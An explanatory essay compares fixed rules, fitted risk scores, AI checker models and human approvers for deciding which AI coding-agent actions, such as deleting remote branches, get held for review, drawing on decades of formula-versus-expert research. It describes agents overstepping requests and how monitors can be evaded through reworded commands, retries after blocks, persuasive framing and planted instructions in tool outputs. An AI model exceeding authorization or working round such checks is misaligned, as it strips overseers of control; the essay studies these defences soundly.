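# Should statistical rules or human judgment decide which AI agent actions are escalated for review?

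## What is escalation, and who or what can decide it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. The model requests each action through a tool call, which an ordinary program then carries out. An action can therefore be stopped after the model requests it but before the program runs it. Escalation means holding an action at that point and sending it for closer review. A written rule, a statistical score, a second AI model or a person could decide which actions to escalate. Researchers in psychology and neighbouring fields have compared formulas with human judgment for most of a century, on questions such as parole and hiring, and their findings are relevant to this choice.

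Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards around the company's coding agent, describes a small incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to select among them, and issued a command to delete whatever matched. The user may well have meant only the branches on their own machine.

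In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program pauses before running that command and shows a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt contains a short description, the command itself and a set of answers: "yes", "no" and often a third that means "yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one". If the user picks yes, the program runs the command, which deletes the branches from the server. The model then receives the output and plans its next step. If the user picks no, the agent's turn ends unless the user adds a comment. In that case, the program sends the comment back as the reason, and the agent tries another approach.

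In this case the approver, the person who must allow or deny the action, also wrote the request and so knows which branches it covered. But the prompt shows a line of command text, and the approver has to notice that the command affects the shared server. The deletion would be an out-of-scope action even if nobody on the team still needed those branches, because an action is out of scope when it goes beyond what the user authorized, whether or not it causes harm.

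The agent's credentials allowed it to delete the branches, so checking them would not have helped. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that permission should attach to each tool call rather than to the agent as a whole. They count even harmless reads as tool calls, so their approach requires a great many decisions.

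### Triage and ruling

Two decisions determine whether the proposed deletion is carried out on the server. The first is triage, which picks the actions to escalate. The second is the ruling, which allows or blocks an escalated action. In the branch case, Claude Code's settings do the triage, and they escalate the deletion because it is not among the commands that run without a prompt. The person at the keyboard then makes the ruling.

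Triage, or choosing which actions go to review, is separate from ruling on those actions, and a scheme can do one well and the other badly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives a clear example in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When the agent wants to go beyond those limits, it has to request approval, and a separate reviewer agent can rule on the request in place of a person. OpenAI calls this a "reviewer swap". It changes who rules on a request but not which actions need approval. Actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review, so even a good reviewer can't stop the agent from wrecking a file it has permission to change. OpenAI therefore advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox's limits.

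The opposite failure also occurs, when a dangerous action is escalated but the reviewer doesn't refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which every tester saw a permission prompt containing a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

Whether rules or people should decide which actions go to review is primarily a question about triage. The reviewer's ruling also matters, because sending the right cases to review achieves nothing if the reviewer approves them without scrutiny. But evidence that people are poor at triage does not by itself show that they are poor at ruling, or the reverse.

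Triage is needed because people can't read everything an agent proposes. Anthropic says a Claude Code user who answers permission prompts makes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts (an earlier figure from the company was 93%). The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, which is more suggestive, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

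The review load is also growing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found Claude Code working on its own for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run side by side. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring system went through tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and about 1,000 conversations raised alerts that went to its safety and security teams. Those reviews came after the agents had acted, so they are not escalation proper, but the ratio of less than one in ten thousand gives some idea of how much selection is needed before a person looks at anything.

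### Four possible deciders

The simplest way to decide is a fixed rule. Claude Code's users can write allow rules, which let a command run, ask rules, which bring up a prompt, and deny rules, which block the command. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. An ask rule for commands that begin with "git push" would have caught the branch deletion in its usual form, because git, the program that keeps track of branches, deletes a remote branch through a push. It would also have caught every harmless push that day. Such rules match the text of a command, so the same push with an extra option inserted after the word "git" does not match. Anthropic warns that a rule of this sort is not a security boundary around the program.

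A fitted risk score gives a number where the rule gives a yes or no. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) builds one using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature. The model uses nine features of an agent's plan, including the number of steps, the estimated cost, and whether any step deletes something or cannot be undone. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is calibrated so that roughly 70% of plans scoring around 0.7 should turn out to be unsafe.

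NEXUS uses a set of fixed rules alongside the score. If exactly one critical rule fires, NEXUS blocks the plan when the score is 0.75 or higher and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. If no rule fires, the plan still goes to the user when the score is 0.70 or higher. Adding the score raised the share of test plans that got the right response (allow, block, confirm or revise) from 37% to 64%, but it didn't change how well NEXUS separated safe plans from unsafe ones. The test plans were synthetic and came from a handful of templates, so these results are weak evidence of how NEXUS would perform on real traffic.

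Unlike a yes-or-no rule, a score can also rank actions by risk. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores each tool call so that reviewers with limited attention can start with the riskiest. It distinguishes what a tool can do in general from what a particular call is about to do, given the request and the session so far. A command line is harmless when the agent uses it to list files, but dangerous after the agent has read a poisoned web page with instructions to find secrets and send them elsewhere.

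The third candidate is a checker, a separate AI model that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode, which has been the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans since August 2026, has one. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and must determine whether the user authorized the action. A text pattern can hardly settle this, because it depends on what the messages mean. By Anthropic's reasoning, the branch deletion should fail that test because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The default block list, part of which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, explicitly includes deleting remote branches.

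People are the fourth decider, and they do more triage than just answering prompts one at a time. A user who answers "yes, and don't ask again" approves one action and also creates a rule that allows a whole family of later ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and many of these rules were broad enough to let nearly anything run. In the purest form of human triage, a person skims every proposed action and picks out the ones that deserve a proper look. This makes little sense at the volumes above, because skimming takes most of the effort of reviewing.

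Actual products use several deciders in sequence, so it only makes sense to ask which decider is best at a particular step. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode applies the user's own rules first, then automatically allows reads and most edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the checker. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode resumes prompting the user. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar arrangement, reports that only a small share of actions reaches its checker, which blocks about 4% of those.

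### Gathering information and combining it

The older research classifies deciders differently, by how they combine information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes mechanical prediction from clinical judgment. Mechanical prediction uses an explicit procedure that always gives the same answer for the same information, such as a regression equation, a table or a simple count, while clinical judgment combines the information informally, in a person's head. The word "clinical" is a little misleading, because researchers also apply it to parole boards and admissions committees.

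The earliest comparison they know of used a very crude formula. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons and 21 facts about each, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences. For each parolee, he counted how many of the facts expert opinion regarded as favourable or unfavourable, giving each fact equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists, who had the same facts available, made their own predictions using their judgment.

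Burgess used fairly hard facts, but the mechanical method does not require them. Grove and Meehl also describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from close to objective, like the duration of the illness, to highly interpretive, like whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale took clinical impressions as inputs and combined them using weights that drew on earlier studies. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats getting the right information and combining it well as separate tasks in hiring and admissions.

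An escalation scheme could work like Wittman's scale. A person or a model would answer a few questions about each proposed action: whether it affects anything other people share, whether the user named the target, and whether anyone can undo it. Answering these takes judgment, sometimes a lot. A formula would then add up the answers and escalate any action whose total passed a cut-off. The branch deletion would score badly on all three questions. So the need to interpret an action is not, by itself, a reason to let a person make the final decision about it.

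Under this division, deny lists and the NEXUS score are mechanical, and an approver at a prompt uses clinical judgment. A checker doesn't fit well in either category. It is software, but nobody has written down how it weighs a vague request against an irreversible command, and it can give different verdicts on the same input (Cursor's engineers used repeated runs to find such cases).

### Two ways to be wrong

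Any of these deciders can let a harmful action through or hold up a harmless one. In this invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful or unauthorized, and a triage rule sorts them as follows.

| | Escalated | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful or unauthorized, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, which is 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the rule flags, which is 99 of 990, or 10%. (Anthropic, like much of the technical literature, writes "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate".) False alarms outnumber misses here by about fifty to one, even though the false-alarm rate is lower, because that rate applies to 990 harmless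 actions and the miss rate applies to only 10 harmful ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the rule escalates an action. With a lower threshold, the same rule might catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions but flag 198 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it would flag fewer of both. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better estimate of risk, based on more predictive information or a better way of combining it.

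The table covers only triage. If the reviewer then blocks 6 of the 8 escalated harmful actions, the whole scheme has stopped 6 of 10, a miss rate of 40%. In general, the share of harmful actions stopped is the share escalated multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer blocks, here 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Even a flawless reviewer could not have stopped more than 8 of the 10. A false alarm at triage takes up a reviewer's time, while a false alarm at the ruling blocks a harmless action, so the agent has to try again or the user loses the work.

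A person who answers approval prompts also has a threshold, which is the level of worry that makes them press no. A formula's threshold is a number that somebody has to choose and can change the next day. An approver's threshold is a habit, and an organization can learn it only by counting the actions that person approves.

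## What did decades of comparing formulas with experts find?

When researchers gave a formula and an expert the same information about a case, the formula usually predicted the outcome at least as well, and often somewhat better. The pattern holds across hundreds of comparisons in psychology, criminology, education and business, but it is weaker in medical diagnosis. None of the comparisons involved AI agents, so it is not obvious how much of the pattern applies to tool calls.

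### From Meehl to the meta-analyses

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the early comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl required the expert and the formula to use the same information and to predict an outcome from a short list, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. He thought open-ended questions still needed an expert. About 20 studies met these requirements, and by Grove and Meehl's later count, the formula equalled or beat the expert in every one.

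In Burgess's parole study, the oldest of them, the tally of favourable facts narrowly beat the psychiatrists. It sorted the extreme cases well, and only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Across all the men, its advantage was smaller. In Recht's summary, the tally was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe, and two of the psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of theirs. For likely violators, the tally was correct 51% of the time, and the two psychiatrists 30% and 51%. Grove and Meehl read the study a little differently, with the psychiatrists slightly ahead on the successes and far behind on the failures. The psychiatrists also left many men unclassified, whereas the tally classified them all.

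Wittman's scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock beat the psychiatric staff by a much wider margin. It was right for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, while the staff were right for 52%. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The staff had an advantage, because they also judged how the treatment had turned out. The scale's inputs were psychiatric impressions, so its success suggests that the staff had useful impressions but combined them badly.

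In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed the growing literature and classified each study by how people had collected the information and how they had combined it. Mechanical combination matched or outperformed expert judgment however the information had been collected, including through interviews. Sawyer concluded that experts might contribute most by recording their judgments in a form that a formula could use.

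The review now usually cited is by Grove, Zald and colleagues, published in 2000. They searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or behaviour, and found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl explain that both methods had to predict the same people's outcomes. The expert could have more information than the formula, as happened in most of the studies, but never less. The reviewers also excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all.

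For each study they took the median difference between the two methods and called a result clear only if that difference was about as large as the one between 50% and 60% accuracy. By that standard, the formula did better in 63 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Having extra information typically did not help experts predict better than a formula. In a study Sarbin published in 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students from test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page personal record and an interview. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

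Grove and Meehl found no profession, type of prediction or other feature that the eight exceptions had in common. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the experts having extra information. Both had long argued for formulas, and a less committed reader could suspect that a few of the eight reflect real skill. But the reviewers checked experience, the most obvious source of such skill, and found that it made little or no difference to how experts did against the formula.

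In nearly half of the studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl count such a tie in the formula's favor because the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. When agents propose hundreds of actions a day, a tie in accuracy would be a strong reason to let a formula choose which ones to escalate, regardless of how the escalated actions are then decided.

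Two later reviews each covered a single field. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of predictions by mental health practitioners. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate. According to Recht, the statistical method did better in 52% of these comparisons, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. The results favored formulas, as in 2000, though experts did better in a slightly larger share of comparisons.

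In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that predictions have no relation to outcomes and 1 means that they match perfectly. For job performance, formulas reached 0.44 and experts 0.28, although the experts knew the jobs and often had extra information about the applicants. For university grades, formulas reached 0.58 and experts 0.48. For a mixed group of other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree, formulas reached 0.47 and experts 0.46. A formula tends to fit the data it was built from better than it fits new data. Under the harshest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes studied but never reversed.

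None of these correlations is high, and even the better method left most of the variation in job performance unexplained. An equally accurate escalation formula would still miss many harmful actions.

### Why formulas do better

Experts are inconsistent. Kuncel and colleagues describe a judge who gives weight to past achievements for one candidate and ignores them for the next. That could be insight, if the judge has noticed something special about the first candidate. To test this, researchers fitted a formula to a judge's own past decisions. The formula applied the judge's average weights to every case, leaving out the case-by-case departures. If those departures contained insight, the judge should have outperformed the formula. In a 1970 study of 29 clinical psychologists, the formulas outperformed 26 of the psychologists they were fitted to. Other studies have generally found almost no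 accuracy in judges' decisions beyond what a good formula captures.

Recht offers a more general explanation, in which the formula's victory is close to a matter of definition. Sort past cases into groups that share exactly the same recorded information. Within a group, some fraction *q* had the bad outcome. A forecaster who knows only the recorded information can't tell the members of the group apart, and so has no basis for giving them different forecasts. If the forecast is *p*, and the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for a bad outcome, 0 otherwise), then the average penalty in the group is

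*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is simply the past rate, which a table can supply.

Suppose that 200 past actions deleted something on a shared server and that 30 of them were unauthorized, so *q* is 0.15. Forecasting 0.15 every time gives an average penalty of 0.1275. An approver whose estimates average 0.15 but waver between 0.05 and 0.25 for no good reason gets an average penalty of 0.1375. The extra 0.01 comes from inconsistency. A formula avoids it because it gives the same action the same score on Monday morning and on Friday evening, after several hundred harmless prompts.

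The wavering would help if the approver leaned towards 0.25 in the cases that turned out to be unauthorized, but that requires information the table lacks. Meehl's example of such information was that a regular cinema-goer had just broken a leg. How often people are right when they overrule a formula on such grounds is a separate question. Recht adds that the argument assumes that people score predictions on average and that past rates continue to hold. Recht calls the game "rigged" because anyone who agrees to be scored by averages has more or less agreed to use statistics.

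### Equal weights

The remaining advantage is sensible weights, though Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the weights hardly need to be sensible. At the University of Oregon, the graduate admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the same students. A regression on three cues (an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college) reached 0.38 on fresh data. Adding up the three cues with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so it proves little on its own, but the pattern recurred elsewhere.

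| Prediction | Human judges | Formula copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

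The random weights in Dawes's figures varied only in size. Each cue still counted in the right direction, so higher grades always raised the prediction. Formulas with these weights beat the judges in all four tasks.

Totals built from the same cues tend to be similar even when their weights differ. If X and Y are unrelated cues, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, even though the first gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse. Regression can find better weights, but with few cases it fits chance patterns in the data. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights start to beat equal ones at 15 or 20 cases per cue. A score with nine features, like the one in NEXUS, would therefore need roughly 135 to 180 labelled plans, and probably more where unsafe plans are rare.

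An invented example shows how this would work for agent actions. It adds a fourth question, whether the action touches more than ten items, to the earlier ones about shared effects, named targets and undoing. Each worrying answer scores 1. The last three columns give the total with equal weights, then with the weights that each of two engineers might argue for.

| Proposed action | Shared | Not named | No undo | Over ten items | Equal weights | Weights 3, 3, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 3, 1 |
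|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all remote branches that match a pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Email a draft to a mailing list nobody mentioned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Email an invoice to the client the user named | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Delete an old log file nobody mentioned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reformat 40 files, as the user asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
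| Read one file the user named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 3, the formula escalates the branch deletion and the mailing-list email. The engineers' weights put the same two actions at the top. The two sets of weights differ only on whether the log file is riskier than the invoice, so arguing over them would have changed little. The time would be better spent choosing the questions, which is where Dawes thinks expertise belongs. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival.

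Equal weighting requires cues on comparable scales, or else a count of 4,000 files will outweigh three yes-or-no answers. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas. Each cue must also point the same way whatever the other answers are. In a simple total, several reassuring answers can outweigh one alarming answer, so an agent that sends a single password to an outside address might score only 2. A fixed rule that escalates such actions regardless of the total would cover that case. In the older studies, allowing for interactions between cues improved formulas by only about two percentage points once Grove and Meehl set aside one unusually large study. Interactions may matter more in agent work, where an otherwise harmless command can be dangerous if it follows a poisoned web page.

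### The evidence from medicine

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, found much less support for formulas. They collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistically derived rule had assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. They measured safety by how many of the people each method cleared had the disease after all. The rule and the doctors were about equally safe in 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%). The rule did worse in 8 (17%) and better in 2 (4%), but in both of those it also raised more false alarms, so no rule beat the doctors on both safety and the number of people cleared.

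Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences between rules and doctors come from where the threshold is set. One study of 8,138 emergency patients tested a rule for ruling out a clot in the lung, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. The rule missed 4% of patients with clots, against 29% for the doctors, but it flagged 75% of patients without clots, against 31%. Its designers had chosen a very cautious threshold, and the figures don't show that the rule was any better than the doctors at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

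A study of 607 patients shows this more directly because it reports one score at two thresholds. The doctors had a miss rate of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. At the lower threshold, the score had a miss rate of 21% and a false-alarm rate of 43%, so it missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. At the higher threshold, its miss rate was 41% and its false-alarm rate was 22%, both close to the doctors' rates. Comparing only the miss rates at the lower threshold would have made the formula look much better than the doctors.

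The wording of the question can also change a doctor's threshold for saying yes. Sanders and colleagues expect a doctor to say yes more readily to "should this patient have a test?" than to "does this patient have the disease?" The same is probably true of reviewing agent actions. A person who readily sends an action for a second look may be unwilling to call it harmful, so an experiment that uses only one of these questions provides little evidence about the other.

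The quality of this evidence is poor. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Some of the flaws favour the rules, since researchers often worked out the rule's answer afterwards and may have known the diagnosis. Others favour the doctors, many of whom filled in a structured form that may have improved their judgment. Two of the three studies of ankle injuries suggested that the rule was wasteful, but the doctors in those studies knew that an X-ray was coming or available anyway, so they had little reason to be cautious in the judgments they recorded. In the third, a French randomized trial, doctors who used the rule X-rayed 79% of patients, compared with 99.6% when doctors decided for themselves.

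The review still deserves weight because the decisions it covers are more like escalation than predicting a student's grades is. Doctors quickly sorted cases, few of them serious, into those that would get a closer look and those that wouldn't. They had also examined the patients in person. It is reasonable to conclude that a formula is not guaranteed to outperform a practised expert with direct access to the case, and that deciding which is better requires comparing both miss rates and false-alarm rates.

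### When expert intuition deserves trust

Doctors in an emergency department may also be better placed to learn than parole psychiatrists. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they nevertheless agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a long chance to learn those cues from quick, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced nurses meet both requirements, but stock pickers don't. In either case, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition deserves trust.

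An approver's job partly meets the requirement of regularity. Commands behave predictably, so a programmer who sees a forced deletion on a shared server knows roughly what it will do. The link between a command and what the user asked for is less regular, because a command that one user wanted can be disastrous for another.

Approvers get very little feedback to learn from. If the approver allows a harmless action, nothing happens. If the approver allows a harmful one, the damage may come to light weeks later, or in someone else's work, with nothing to connect it to that prompt. A denied action never runs, so the approver can't find out whether the denial was right. Dawes describes a related trap in which a waiter expects certain diners to tip badly, gives them poor service, and takes the small tip as proof of good judgment. Harmful actions are also rare. At 100 prompts a day, with one harmful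 action in 1,000, an approver would see one about every ten days and might not recognize it.

Kahneman and Klein also noted that algorithms beat people in two different settings. In the first, which includes most of Meehl's studies, the cues are weak and people use them inconsistently. In the second, the right answer is nearly always obvious, but people fail because their attention lapses. Approving permission prompts looks more like the second. Most of the testers who let Anthropic's plainly dangerous command through would presumably have recognized the danger if asked about it directly. If so, practice would not help them much, and a formula would do better because it applies the same checks to the four-hundredth command as to the first.

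### Whether the finding carries over to agent actions

Some of Meehl's conditions fit agent actions well. The decision has few possible answers, and a tool call is already text that a program can read, unlike a parole file in 1928. Three other conditions are less certain to hold: the formula and the expert must have the same information, someone must eventually learn the outcome, and new cases must resemble the ones used to build the formula.

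A person approving an agent's action may have more information than a formula, or less. An approver who wrote the request knows what they meant by it, and some of that may not appear in the session. In the older studies, the expert was forecasting somebody else's future. A user deciding whether an action is authorized is partly consulting their own intentions, and no formula can do that for them. But the approver may see only one line of command text, while a formula could use the whole session and the list of branches about to be deleted. Grove and his colleagues excluded every study in which the expert had less information than the formula. A test of agent actions that gave people less information might show only that they need a better prompt. When the formula lacks the user's intention, the obvious remedy is to ask the user and let the formula use the answer, much as Wittman's scale used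 psychiatrists' impressions. The older findings fit a reviewer who didn't write the request better, because that person has no such private knowledge.

Outcomes are harder to establish for agent actions than for parole, where an official record shows who went back to prison. Somebody has to judge whether an action went beyond what the user authorized, and the formula is then trained to predict that person's judgment. Blocked actions have no outcome to record. Giving every cue equal weight avoids the need for outcome data, and Dawes recommends it for cases where nobody can measure the result. But whoever writes the formula still has to judge which cues matter, and without outcomes nobody can check whether it works.

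The resemblance between old and new cases is the most doubtful of the three. Recht warns that prediction rules become outdated, and notes that technology companies retrain theirs constantly while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have lost their value. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for a long time. They add that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a cue's relationship to the outcome reverses, and that experts who see a change coming can adjust the weights. Grove and Meehl point out that an expert's intuitions also come from past cases, and may work no better in a new setting than an equation does.

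These replies are persuasive for managers and patients, but agents change faster. A long plan might be a warning sign with one model and routine with its successor a few months later, and a score that counts steps would then raise false alarms. The formula would need regular checks against recent actions. Grove and Meehl thought a few hundred cases were enough to see how a borrowed formula performs in a new clinic, but they were discussing outcomes far more common than a harmful tool call.

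Agents may also change what they do in response to the rule, which the people in the older studies had little opportunity to do. A parolee could not change his age or his past offences to improve Burgess's tally. A coding agent whose command has just been blocked often tries another way to finish the task, and the next attempt may pass only because the rule doesn't cover it. An agent could do this without intending to evade the rule, for example by finding through trial and error a form of "git push" that the text pattern misses. If developers trained a model in an environment where the rule interrupted its work, the model might learn to prefer actions that score low, including some that are no safer. The cues would then stop predicting harm, even though the formula had worked well on last month's data.

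We can't tell from comparisons on parolees and students how serious this is in practice, but it does affect which cues are worth using. An agent can avoid a cue about wording by rewriting the command. To avoid a cue about effects, such as whether data on a shared server will be lost, it would have to leave the data alone or hide the effect from whatever measures it.

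## How do today's automated checkers decide, and do they count as statistical rules?

Anthropic instructs the checker in Claude Code's auto mode to judge what a command does rather than how the agent worded it. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the checker has to assess the script, and if the agent joins several commands into one line, the checker has to assess the whole line. A language model can often do this where a text pattern would be unreliable, but it lacks some of the consistency that helped formulas beat experts.

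### How auto mode reaches a verdict

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the checker mainly handles shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder. Reads, edits inside the project folder and most actions covered by the user's own rules bypass it. Anthropic lets the edits through because version control keeps the earlier copies and the user can review the changes later.

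Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Narrow rules still apply and can cause misses, because a matching command may include an option or a file path that the rule's author didn't consider. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends these rules too and sends nearly every shell command to the checker, which adds some delay.

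The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a yes or no on whether to block the action, without any reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs at once. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user wanted. An employee had denied each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the second stage lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

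The second stage receives only the actions the first has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not raise new ones. By these figures, it cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones. That is much better than raising the threshold at random, but the two stages together let through more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

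A miss rate of 17% is about nine actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good.

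As a compromise, Anthropic's March design let the checker read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent couldn't argue for its action, and removed tool outputs because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the checker did worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the chosen design leaves out tool outputs, if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the checker can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

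Anthropic has since given the checker slightly more information. According to its documentation page *Permission modes*, the checker now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that users write for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also gives the checker information on whether any exists.

The checker's rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic ranks them in four tiers. The strictest rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, apply whatever the user says. Below them are rules against destructive actions, which a listed exception or an explicit request can override. A general request doesn't count, so "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A simple program could apply this order of precedence, but only the model can judge whether a message is specific enough.

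When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After repeated blocks, a person takes over, and auto mode resumes once that person approves an action. When nobody was available to take over, Claude Code in March ended the run after the same number of blocks. By late November, Anthropic had changed this, and the agent now carries on without the blocked action.

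The March figures are for an older checker that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The current default is Claude Sonnet 5. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it gave no new results for the 10,000 ordinary calls or the 52 overeager actions. It did report an experiment, which also tested people, in which the checker missed 11% of a set of plainly dangerous commands.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

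In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox screens out most actions before review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. A reviewer agent saw the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

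OpenAI gives this reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its checker. The reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it seldom does. The extra information often lets the reviewer identify a command's target. In exchange, OpenAI accepts the risk, which Anthropic chose to avoid, that the agent's framing or a hostile document will sway the verdict.

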